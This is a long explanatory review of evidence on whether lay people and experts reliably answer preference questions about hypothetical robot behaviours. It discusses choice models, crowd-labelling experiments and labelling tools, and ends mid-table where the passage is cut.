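# Can People Reliably Answer Preference Questions About Hypothetical Robot Scenarios, and Do Experts Answer Them Better Than Novices?

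## What is a preference question about a robot, and what would count as a wrong answer?

A preference question, or query, asks a person to choose between, rank or rate a robot's possible behaviours. A typical one shows two short clips of a simulated car changing lanes, or two routes across a floor plan, and asks which the person prefers. Researchers use the answers to estimate what people want from the robot, then train or program it to match. Chatbot developers use the same technique on pairs of written replies.

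Many of the people who answer preference questions about robots have never programmed one, and many of the behaviours they judge are hypothetical. No experiment appears to have varied both the expertise of the respondents and the complexity of the questions for imagined robot scenarios. The evidence on whether such answers are reliable therefore has to come from neighbouring fields: user studies with robots, experiments with paid online labellers, and survey research in economics and health on what people say they would choose. A question about someone's own preference has no answer key, so "wrong answer" needs a definition before any of this evidence can count for or against reliability.

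### Why engineers ask, and why they ask about things that have not happened

An engineer can specify what a robot should aim for by writing a reward function, a rule that scores every behaviour, and the robot then looks for behaviour that scores well. Alternatively, people can demonstrate the task and the robot can infer the goal from what they do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes problems with both methods. Reward functions for complex tasks are very hard to write correctly by hand. Demonstrations may not show what people want, because robot arms with many joints are difficult to steer and because people's habits and cognitive limits affect what they do. For example, Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. If so, a car that copied its owner's driving would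 be less timid than the owner wants.

Asking for numbers does not help much either. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that people struggle to say how much reward a manoeuvre deserves, and so they ask only which of two manoeuvres is better. The price is that one comparison carries very little information, whereas a demonstration contains an action at every moment. Their system makes up for this by generating its own pairs of behaviours, selecting each pair so that the answer will eliminate as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. (Pairs selected this way are often nearly tied, and later methods try to pick easier ones.)

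Preference questions can be about real situations, but real trials with a robot are slow, and some are dangerous. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns by trial and error, which would have to hit a post to learn not to hit posts. Other situations have not come up yet. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, consider a home heating controller that could take advantage of electricity prices that drop while the owner is asleep. The owner's past behaviour doesn't show what they would want at that price and hour, so the controller has to ask in advance. But the researchers assume in their model that answers get noisier the further the question is from the person's recent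 experience.

A hypothetical scenario is a situation that somebody has described, drawn or simulated for the question, and that the person answering is not in. The clearest example of a system that uses such scenarios is ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a plain-language account of the same work, explains the motive with the example of a mobile robot that should be able to learn that ditches are bad without driving into one.

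ReQueST starts from recorded data. From these it learns a model of how situations begin and a model of what follows from each action, which together serve as a rough simulator. It then uses the simulator to compute behaviours from scratch, without moving anything in the real world, and a user labels what happens in them as good, unsafe or neutral. A neural network learns to predict the labels, the system computes new behaviours in the light of what the network has learned, and the cycle repeats. The search for new behaviours has four targets:

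- behaviours whose reward the network is most uncertain about;
- behaviours the network scores very highly, which expose cases where it has mistaken something bad for something good;
- behaviours it scores very low, which bring unsafe states into view;
- behaviours unlike any that the user has labelled so far.

Another setting controls the trade-off between realism and informativeness. If the search can include behaviours that are implausible under the simulator, it can find ones whose labels would be more useful, but the clips then look less like anything that could happen. This matters a lot for reliability, because the questions most useful to the algorithm may be the ones furthest from the respondent's experience. The 2019 experiments could not test how reliably people answer such questions, because their "users" were programs that labelled each state by the true rule. The results therefore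 show that the method works if the answers are right.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used feedback from real people to train an agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, one version of which had a cliff edge to fall off. Contractors spent 160 hours recording careful exploration, from which the system learned its simulator. They spent another 10 hours scoring generated clips, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. In the cliff-edge version, the resulting agent had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than a conventional one. This is encouraging, but the method assumes that a person can recognise when a clip contains danger or is heading towards it, which requires clips good enough to judge. The researchers also told the contractors to reward closeness to the nearest apple and give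 negative scores near the edge. The contractors therefore applied a given rule to imagined scenes well enough to train a working agent, but were not asked for their own preferences.

In a method from Kazantzidis and colleagues, a user drives a car around a learned simulator for a few minutes, crashes included. A user then compares pairs of clips from those drives and gives a reason for each choice. The reason affects how much the choice counts in the training data. With one sensible set of weights, a preference given because the other clip was unsafe counts as 1, and an ordinary preference as 0.75. Imagined behaviour is also becoming routine in robotics more widely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, describes systems that rank candidate behaviours entirely in simulation before a robot executes any of them.

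### From a choice to a reward function

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up one robot behaviour, such as driving a particular route. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that people may care about, such as its duration or the distance it keeps from people. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses the simplest kind of reward function, which is also very common. It is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Learning what somebody wants then means finding the weights.

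A person's preferences about a delivery robot in an office building could be described by a score that drops one point for each minute of delivery time and three points each time the robot passes close to a pedestrian.

| Route | Minutes | Close passes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −13 |
| B | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| C | 9 | 0 | −9 |

Choosing between A and B is a trade-off question, because each route is better on one feature and worse on the other. This person should prefer B, but only slightly. Choosing between A and C involves no trade-off, because A is slower than C and passes closer to somebody. This makes A a dominated option, meaning it is worse on at least one feature and better on none.

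People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, and the standard model of choice allows for that. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it for any set of options. For two it reduces to

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

where R is the reward of a route and β, the consistency parameter, sets how sharply choices follow differences in reward. With β = 1, the one-point gap between A and B means that the person picks B about 73% of the time. The gap between A and C is four points, and the person picks A only about 2% of the time. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at β = 5 the person would pick B over A more than 99 times in 100. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by imagining somebody who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best one. The wider the margin, the lower β.

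The system has to reason in the opposite direction, inferring the weights from the choice. If people never erred, an answer of "B" would prove that this person minds a close pass more than two minutes of delay, since B takes two minutes longer. The system could then permanently rule out every weighting that makes a close pass less bad than that. Because people do err, the answer only changes how probable each weighting is. Suppose the system considers it equally likely that the person minds a close pass as much as three minutes of delay or as much as one. A one-minute person scores route A at −11 and B at −12, and so picks B only 27% of the time. One answer of "B" therefore raises the probability of the three-minute weighting from 50% to 73%. If a three-minute person mistakenly answers "A", that probability instead falls to 27%, which a few more answers will probably correct. But a system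 that assumed β = 5 would put the probability of the true weighting below 1% after the same mistake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found more generally that assuming people are more consistent than they are does particular harm to what the system learns.

People's choices alone are not enough to measure β, because doubling every weight and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities in the formula. Someone who minds delays and close passes intensely but answers carelessly therefore looks the same as someone who minds them mildly and answers with care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states formally that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the experimenter already knows the rewards. Without such a task, researchers usually set β to 1.

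The model also assumes that mistakes are random and most common when the options are close. Random mistakes vary from answer to answer and tend to cancel when a system combines many of them. But a respondent who never notices the symbol for a close pass on the floor plan will make a systematic error, choosing A over B again and again for the same reason. The model would represent this respondent as a very consistent person who does not care about pedestrians. It is debatable how much this matters in practice. The 2022 study of β found that the model can approximate many known biases reasonably well once β is learned from data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to using one fixed β for every answer and lets it vary with how reliable each answer is likely to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and calls for richer models of how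 people with limited time and attention decide.

### Four standards for a reliable answer

Suppose a respondent picks route A over route B. The person may have chosen A by mistake, or may have missed its close pass on the drawing. Or a close pass may bother this person less than a minute's delay, in which case A is the better route for them and the answer is correct. The choice alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

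In one of Bıyık's driving studies, one user preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some of the collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed. In a task where a robot knocks a capsule towards two baskets, some users preferred a shot that missed both to one that landed in the nearer basket, because the miss was at least an attempt at the farther one. An engineer judging by common sense would have marked several of these answers wrong. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) likewise note that when a powered exoskeleton is tuned for comfort, there is no true comfort function to check the wearer's answers against. They list as an open problem how to tell poor teaching from a poor model of what the user wants.

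Researchers therefore fall back on substitutes for the missing answer key, and four of them recur.

**Agreement with an assigned preference.** An experimenter can create an answer key by telling participants which priorities to use, such as one point against each minute and three against each close pass. Under that rule, Route B is correct for everybody, and the share of correct answers measures how well people read the options, combine the features and report the result. Economists do this by telling participants how much money each option is worth to them. *Discrete Choice under Oaths* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports that, under standard conditions, participants chose the most profitable option at most 56% of the time when no money was at stake and at most 60% when it was. *Are choice experiments reliable?* (Luchini and Watson, 2014) also found little evidence that payment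 helps. Neither experiment involved robots, but the results suggest that a lack of motivation doesn't explain all such errors.

Assigning people a preference cannot test whether they know and report their own. It may also make the task harder than the real one, because they have to keep somebody else's priorities in mind. *The impact of health vs. non-health goals on individuals' lifestyle program choices*, a survey that assigned participants a goal, raises the possibility that those with a different goal in real life found the choices more difficult.

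**Avoidance of dominated options.** For this test, the experimenter needs to know only which direction is better on each feature. Anybody who wants quick deliveries and undisturbed pedestrians should choose route C over route A, whatever the exact weights. Failures suggest inattention or a misreading, though not always. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students, depending on their profession, chose a job that was worse on its listed features. The researchers kept these students in the data because such answers can follow from a respondent's own legitimate rule. In the robot case, somebody might reject the nine-minute route because they suspect it means a faster robot and do not want one in the corridor.

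Passing is weak evidence in any case, because a respondent who looks only at the minutes will always choose C over A. The question also contains no trade-off, so it cannot test whether people weigh one feature against another accurately, which is what a robot's designers most need to know.

**The same answer when asked again.** Survey researchers often repeat a question later in the questionnaire and count how many people change their answers. Under the choice model, this count means little on its own. A person with β = 1 and stable priorities, answering independently each time, would give the same answer twice only 61% of the time for A against B, but 96% of the time for A against C. So low agreement may only mean that the options were close. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice experiments (surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options described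 by several features), warns that a changed answer does not contradict the theory behind the method. High agreement can mislead too, because a respondent who never sees the close-pass symbol will easily pass this test.

**Agreement with choices made in the real situation.** Researchers can have the person work in the corridor while the robot drives both routes, then ask again and compare the answers. This test comes closest to showing whether the robot will suit people once it is there, which is what designers want to know. It can also expose hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. Economists study this bias by varying the stakes. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, ran a field experiment whose versions ranged from financially binding decisions to ones with no direct financial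 consequences.

A person's real choice is an imperfect check on their hypothetical answer. People make mistakes in real situations too, and living with a robot may change what they want from it, so an answer that conflicts with a later choice may have been accurate when they gave it. The larger problem is that some choices are too dangerous to test. Nobody can check an answer about a cliff edge by sending the robot over it, and danger was one of the main reasons for asking hypothetically.

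Each standard can reveal different faults, so results from several are more informative than any one result. Someone who avoids dominated options and gives consistent answers when asked again, but does badly with assigned priorities, is probably paying attention but having trouble combining the features. Someone who does well on all three but chooses differently in the corridor has more likely failed to imagine what the corridor would be like.

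### Expert in what?

"Expert", like "wrong", needs a careful definition. Baraka and colleagues assume that a person teaching a robot has some expertise relevant to the task, but not necessarily in robotics, machine learning or teaching. For preference questions, this gives three kinds of experience, and a person can have one without the others. The first is experience with the task. A hospital porter with twenty years on the job knows which corridors fill up at noon and which patients startle easily. The second is experience with robots. A robotics engineer may know none of what the porter knows, but can tell how much room the machine needs to stop, and which oddities in a generated clip come from the simulator and would never happen on a real floor. The third is experience with the questioning system. Someone who has answered dozens of its questions knows how the system defines a close pass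 and what it infers from a choice.

Studies that compare "experts" with "novices" often vary only one of these. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* compares doctors with lay people, who differ in task expertise. Its pilot work found misunderstandings about true-positive and true-negative rates, so the researchers added training to the survey. The training supplies some of the missing knowledge, but it also gives people practice with the questionnaire. *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a study of how health surveys prepare their respondents, cites evidence that tutorials and practice questions change both the amount of noise in the answers and the preferences people report, for example by anchoring people on the first values they see. A respondent with a lot of practice may therefore answer more consistently but still report priorities that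 the questionnaire partly produced.

An expert's answers also can't simply be used to judge whether a novice's are correct. An engineer's judgement is a reasonable standard for whether the robot will stop in time, but the engineer has no special authority over the person it will drive past in deciding how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to keep it away from people.

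## How often do lay people answer correctly when the right answer is known?

In experiments with an answer key, lay people working unaided answer between 45% and 75% of questions correctly. Those who are also shown the relevant totals or given the alternatives explicitly usually get between 75% and 90% right. This evidence comes from a handful of robot and planning studies whose tasks differ too much for an average to mean much. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) defines the score in the obvious way, as the percentage of questions on which a person picks the trajectory that the known reward function ranks highest. But researchers have more often reported majority votes, odds, or the similarity between two sets of weights, all of which are easy to misread.

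### Crowds judging a simulated walker

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran by far the largest of these experiments in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* Engineers usually test preference-learning methods with a program that answers the questions by always choosing the clip that scores higher under a hand-written reward function. The researchers wanted to know whether people would answer the same way. They recruited 2,033 paid workers from 46 countries and showed them pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged figure. The workers read a description of standing, walking or running and chose the clip that better matched it, or answered that the clips were equally good or that they could not tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The recruitment platform kept the workers anonymous, so their experience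 with robots is unknown, though a crowd this large was probably mostly novices.

In the first round, the figure had not yet learned anything about the tasks and moved more or less at random. The researchers used the same 200 pairs for all three tasks and discarded 27 on which "cannot tell" won. The majority label matched the program's choice on 71% of the remaining pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Since the clips were identical, the gap between walking and running must come from what people were asked to look for.

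The 42% of pairs that didn't match include ties as well as wrong answers. The program never declared a tie, since two clips hardly ever earn exactly the same total, so every tie the crowd declared counted as a mismatch. Metcalf and colleagues don't count these ties separately, but an invented figure shows their possible effect. A 58% match on 173 pairs is about 100 pairs. If the crowd had called 35 of the 173 a tie, it would have picked a winner on 138 and agreed with the program on 100 of those, or 72%. A tie may well be the better answer when both figures are thrashing on the floor and the formula scores them almost equally.

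Majority voting has the opposite effect, because it hides individual mistakes. If each worker had an independent 60% chance of picking the right clip out of two, the majority vote of 50 workers would be right about 90% of the time. So a single worker in this experiment probably matched the program less often than the majority did. Careless slips probably don't explain most of the remaining mismatches, because the vote should have removed many of them. Ties, nearly equal pairs, and a shared idea of running that differs from the formula are more plausible explanations.

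People sometimes disagree with the reward formula even when they can see its scores. In a smaller study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward printed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect to a viewer.

Crowds can come much closer to an answer key written by people. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback, used about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). On one driving task, their labels agreed with those of experts 98% of the time. But that figure covers only the labels left after quality control, which raised agreement by checking workers against a small set of expert answers and discarding labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

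### Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy

Metcalf and colleagues also trained one set of simulated walkers on the crowd's answers and another on the program's. Each score below is the reward a walker earned divided by the reward earned by a walker trained directly on the formula, so 1 means they did equally well.

| Task | Majority matched the program, first round | Score after first round: crowd / program | Score after last round: crowd / program |
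|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round of questions, walkers trained on people's answers did better on all three tasks than walkers trained on a program's answers, which were supposed to be correct. The researchers suggest that the ties in people's answers helped, because the program forced a strong preference onto pairs that barely differed. Averaged over all ten rounds, the two groups of walkers performed about equally well. After the last round, the walkers trained on people's answers did worse on every task, and much worse on standing.

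The researchers think that the workers struggled once the clips began to resemble the target behaviour, when they had to tell a good performance from a slightly better one. Yet the workers agreed with each other more over the same period. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the choices had simply become harder, agreement should have dropped. Elsewhere, the researchers suggest that the choices became easier because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. It is hard to see how both could be the main explanation.

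A third explanation is that the workers were converging on a standard of their own. The walker trained to walk from human answers ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once, and still earned about 80% of the available reward for walking. So the formula didn't perfectly define the task either. The formula was also used to score both walkers at the end, which favoured the one whose training answers came from it. Some of the crowd's late deficit may therefore be a difference of opinion about what good standing or walking looks like, though the experiment can't separate this from error.

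Filtering by agreement did not reliably help. The researchers took the first round's answers and trained walkers on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 with the least. For walking, the high-agreement pairs scored 0.56 and the random pairs 0.87. For standing, the scores were 0.55 and 0.66. The high-agreement pairs did better only on running, at 1.08 against 1.01, and that difference was within the noise. The pairs with the least agreement did worst on all three tasks, so disagreement does carry some information about quality. But the pairs everybody agrees on are probably the obvious ones, and a system learns little from those.

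Training on human answers does not always give much worse results than training on simulated ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips instead of comparing them, and training on their ratings produced only slightly worse behaviour than training on simulated ratings. However, several of the eight had experience in machine learning, so this is weaker evidence about lay people.

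### Applying somebody else's priorities

The workers in the walker experiment had only a verbal description of the task and could not see the formula used to score their answers. Assigned preferences remove that problem because participants know exactly which rule to apply.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested this with a robot delivering a package inside a building. Each participant received a cost profile that set prices for travel time (for example, $1 per second), collisions and intruding on private areas. Participants then saw a map and the robot's proposed route, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and judged whether it was the best route available under those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios. In the other half, the robot had planned with different priorities, and a better route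 existed.

About half of the 99 participants whose answers counted also received an explanation of the trade-off. It showed one to three alternative routes and described what each would gain and lose, for example that another route would save five minutes but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are not probabilities, and the published regression coefficients give a clearer picture when converted. For a typical participant facing a typical question with no explanation and a correct plan, the coefficient is 0.75, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)) is 68%. The same conversion for the other three cases gives:

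| | Robot's plan was the best | A better plan existed |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| With explanation | 89% correct | 75% correct |

The top row overstates how well participants judged the plans. Without an explanation, they accepted 68% of the good plans but also 56% of the bad ones, so their approval was a weak sign that a plan suited the assigned priorities. With an explanation, they accepted 89% of the good plans and only 25% of the bad. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and the ratings were almost the same whether or not a better plan existed, so they did not help identify mistakes.

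Arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause. Participants had all passed a test on how to apply a cost profile, could use a calculator, and worked out the total cost of each proposed route. The researchers excluded seven people who gave unreasonable totals or failed an easy check question. The others could calculate the cost of the proposed route, but to reject it they had to find a lower-cost one on the map, which is much harder. An ordinary preference question supplies the alternative, so the results with explanations are probably the better guide to how people would do on one. Even these results may slightly overstate how well lay people do, because the participants were very experienced online workers, each with more than 50,000 completed tasks, and most preference questions about robots show a clip or a drawing without a list of expected times and collisions.

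*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an ordinary preference question. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's judgements.) Participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Moves use fuel, coins earn a little, hitting a sheep ends the game with a heavy penalty, and reaching the destination earns 50 points. Participants then saw two short paths from the same starting point and chose the one they preferred.

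Even when every rule was known, there were two reasonable ways to decide the right answer. One favours the path that has earned more points so far, which is how most preference-learning systems assume people choose. The other favours the path that reflects better decisions, taking into account where the van ends up. Suppose the van starts ten moves from its destination, each move loses a point, a coin earns a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. Path one goes three moves the wrong way and collects two coins, scoring −1. Path two goes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, scoring −3. Path one is ahead so far, but its van is now 13 moves away and can finish with at most 36 points, while the van on path two is seven moves away and can finish with 40.

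| What participants had, besides the rules | Chose the path with the higher score so far | Chose the path with better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49–60% | 56–73% |
| The relevant score on screen | 75% | 76% |
| Training in that standard | 76% | 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 86% | 73% |

Unaided participants did not do much better than chance when scored with the first answer key. The same answers scored noticeably higher with the second key, by up to 15 percentage points. The top row gives ranges because each experiment had its own comparison group. Small differences in the table mean little because most groups had only nine or ten people, each answering 50 questions, although the groups in the on-screen experiment had about 40 people each.

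Help raised the match with the score so far by around 20 percentage points or more. More surprisingly, about a quarter of answers still missed the key when the score was on screen or when participants had just learned to calculate it. Participants in the on-screen experiment had not been told to choose by the score, but those in the training experiment had, and they had practised with feedback. Some mismatches may come from pairs with equal scores, where neither option wins under a strict key, and tiredness and slips probably account for some too. In a new game, participants trained in the decision-based standard matched that standard no better than people without the training, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned the simpler rule.

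These percentages also exclude many participants. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on a quiz about the rules, or who ever preferred a path ending in the worst possible outcome to one that did not. This removed 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in another experiment, which varied the wording of the question. The quiz was not especially hard. One item asked what happens when the van runs into a sheep, and another asked whether hitting a roadblock could ever be a good choice (it could, if the way around cost more). A developer who collected answers from everyone who signed up, without this filter, should expect lower accuracy than the table suggests.

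### Setting a trade-off directly

People can also adjust the balance between goals themselves instead of choosing between finished options. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, asked 24 people, all but one of them university students, to pick routes for a robot in a town with obstacles and enemies. Participants received a written order with the priorities, such as a quick and safe route with no concern for being seen, and carried it out with four interfaces. On one they mixed three colours standing for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely", on another they moved three sliders, and on a third they pointed to a spot in a coloured triangle. All three highlighted the matching route on a map. On the fourth, participants drew the route themselves by placing waypoints.

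The researchers report at least 90% accuracy on the first three interfaces and significantly lower accuracy with waypoints. Accuracy here means cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two sets of proportions point in the same direction, not the share of answers that were right. An order for a quick and safe route corresponds to 50% quickly, 0% stealthily and 50% safely. A participant who set 70%, 0% and 30% would score 93%, and one who left the controls at their starting position, an equal mix of all three, would score 82%. The starting position would score only 58% for an order that named a single goal, so the measure is still informative. But a participant could score 90% and still be quite imprecise about how much of one goal to give up for another.

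The participants also had a lot of help. They watched a 19-minute tutorial, practised on each interface, and could see the route change as they adjusted the mix. Harder tasks did not lower accuracy overall, although the effect of difficulty varied with the interface. The study shows fairly well that students from fields as different as nursing and film can turn a stated priority into roughly the right setting when the interface generates the routes. They did worse when they had to invent the route and balance the goals at the same time. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants similarly had trouble finding better routes on a map.

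In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues asked online workers to find good compromises in three planning problems, with 40 people on each: two trucks delivering five packages, a parent fitting errands and children's activities into an afternoon, and a Mars rover with limited power, storage and time. Each problem had between 13 and 15 desirable goals, far too many to achieve together, and each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants selected the goals they wanted, a planner tried to achieve them, and participants revised their selection based on the result. They received £5, plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for higher point totals. Half of them could also ask why a plan had left something out, and would learn, for example, that shopping before sports meant missing the music lesson.

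People who could ask such questions tended to find better compromises. The advantage was clearest on the parent's afternoon, the most familiar problem. The truck problem was easier, and people without explanations reached about 60% of the maximum score within six minutes. On the rover problem, both groups had reached only about 80% after half an hour. People who had already used the tool on an earlier problem did better on the rover problem than newcomers, whether or not they had explanations, but those who chose to return may also have been more motivated.

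The scores in this study measure patience as well as understanding, because many participants stopped once they reached 60%, the threshold for the first bonus, and earning a higher bonus took much more work. Exclusions also weaken the comparison between the groups, despite random assignment. The researchers excluded 11 of the 50 people in the explanation group because they never asked a question, but only two of the 36 in the other group, which had no similar test of engagement. Part of the explanation group's advantage could come from the removal of its least interested participants.

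### What an assigned preference tests

To answer correctly under an assigned preference, people must understand the task, calculate and, in some of these tasks, search for a better option. The failed quizzes and wrongly approved routes suggest that people have more trouble with understanding and searching than with arithmetic.

To find out where people go wrong, it is important to score the answers themselves. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also told participants which priorities to apply, but scored the reward function that the system learned from six answers. On a tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and true reward functions ranged from 0.51 to 0.97, depending on how the system chose its questions. A low correlation could mean poor answers or uninformative questions.

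People may answer real preference questions less reliably than these results suggest, because deciding how much delay they would accept to avoid a close pass may be the hardest part. They may also answer more reliably, because someone who hates having a robot brush past them can choose the longer route without doing any arithmetic.

People's own views can still affect their answers. After the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 among those who had learned to choose by the score so far and 6.3 among those who had learned to choose by the quality of the decisions. When people apply a rule they only partly agree with, an answer that is wrong by that rule may be the one they prefer.

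Fixed points also discourage people from revising their priorities, as they often would with real goals. Eifler and colleagues designed their planning tool for users who do not yet know what each goal is worth to them, and who might care less about one after discovering how many others it rules out. Their participants could make the same discovery, but because the points did not change, anyone who changed their mind about what mattered would have scored worse.

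## What do people overlook or interpret differently from the researcher?

A surprising answer to a preference question can have three causes. The person may have missed something in the clip, seen it but not known how much it should matter, or given a good answer to a different question from the one the researcher modeled. Clearer clips and more practice can help with missed details and unsettled priorities, but they do little when the researcher misreads the answer. Collecting more misread answers only increases the system's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

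### Missed details and unsettled priorities

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) watched 12 people answer an ordinary set of preference questions, then built a labelling tool to address the problems that came up. The participants were aged 19 to 28 and mostly unfamiliar with robotics. Each compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm picked up one of six cans from a table and put it in a bin. Afterwards, they watched recordings of their own screens and explained what they had been thinking.

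All 12 participants put either safety or efficiency first. They found it harder to turn that priority into a way of choosing, because they didn't know what the robot could do or what was normal for it. One participant first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he thought the robot probably couldn't pick it up. After he saw the robot push a can over and still grab it, he changed his mind about how much knocking one over mattered. Others couldn't say whether the gripper had taken a long path because they didn't know how long its paths usually were.

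If someone's view of knocked-over cans changes halfway through the questions, the answers before and after come from two different reward functions, which is a problem for a method that assumes fixed weights. A system that fits one function to all the answers will learn a compromise that the person never held, even though none of the answers was a mistake.

Participants also missed details. One did not notice a minor collision between the can and the table. The videos didn't show how hard the gripper squeezed, and one participant pointed out that he couldn't judge power use without knowing which joints consume the most. Boredom added to the problem, with one person calling the task "incredibly tedious" and many repeatedly asking how many pairs were left, although the average labelling session lasted only 15 minutes.

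Lyu and colleagues' tool measures 11 features of every clip, from collisions and path length to smoothness and grip angle. It shows labellers very different clips first, so that they learn the robot's range before making fine distinctions. Buttons under the videos jump to moments that are easy to miss, such as a collision or the point where the can comes closest to the table edge. A chart shows where a clip falls among all the others on its most unusual feature. After roughly every ten pairs, the tool repeats an old one and displays a message praising the labeller's care if the answers match, or suggesting a break if they don't.

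To evaluate the tool, the researchers recruited 42 new participants, again mostly unfamiliar with robotics. Each judged 105 pairs and 10 repeats. Half used the tool, and the other half saw two plain videos side by side.

| | Plain videos | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| "I can easily establish comparison criteria" (1–7) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
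| "I may overlook some important details" (1–7) | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The gain in consistency was significant, and it amounts to one more matching answer out of ten. It doesn't show that the answers were more accurate, because the study had no answer key and the researchers did not train a reward function on the answers to test how well it worked.

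The gain also has less flattering possible explanations. People using the tool learned from its messages that somebody was checking their consistency, while the other group never learned this. The tool also showed the most distinct pairs early, and early pairs had the most chances to be repeated, so its repeats may have been easier. The charts highlight the feature on which a clip is most unusual, which may not be the one that matters most to the person. A labeller who starts avoiding whatever the chart highlights will be very consistent, but part of the preference will have come from the tool.

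The most useful result comes from interviews afterwards, in which the researchers went through the 11 features with the 21 people who had seen plain videos and asked which ones they had noticed. Everyone had noticed collisions as a type of event, but 18 had missed power use, 14 contact force, and eight the can's orientation. Six or seven people had missed each of speed, path length and total time. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, since the same people had been fairly sure of their answers.

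That seems too harsh for power and force, which the videos didn't show. People who don't care about a can's angle also have little reason to notice it, and several people in the earlier interviews dismissed such specialist measures as unimportant. Time and speed are more worrying because both are visible and an engineer would include them in almost any reward function for this task. If a third of labellers don't notice them, their answers will train the system as if they didn't mind a slow robot.

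### Judging the clip, or judging the decision

People who notice everything can still disagree with the answer key, because the key depends on what they are meant to judge. In the delivery-van game described earlier, the same answers scored differently depending on whether the right path was the one with more points so far or the one with better decisions. Researchers call the first standard partial return and the second regret, and each has its own model of how people choose.

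Partial return is the total reward that the robot collects within the clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, and the consistency parameter β is 1, the model is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as an alternative. Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, including where it leaves the robot. Let V be the most reward that the robot could still collect from a given position if it acted perfectly from then on. When chance plays no part,

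regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

A perfect clip has a regret of zero, and the model favours the clip with less regret.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip 1, the car starts safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In clip 2, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape, the best outcome it could achieve. Suppose a scrape loses one point, a crash loses ten, and nothing else affects the score.

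| | Clip 1: about to crash | Clip 2: escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
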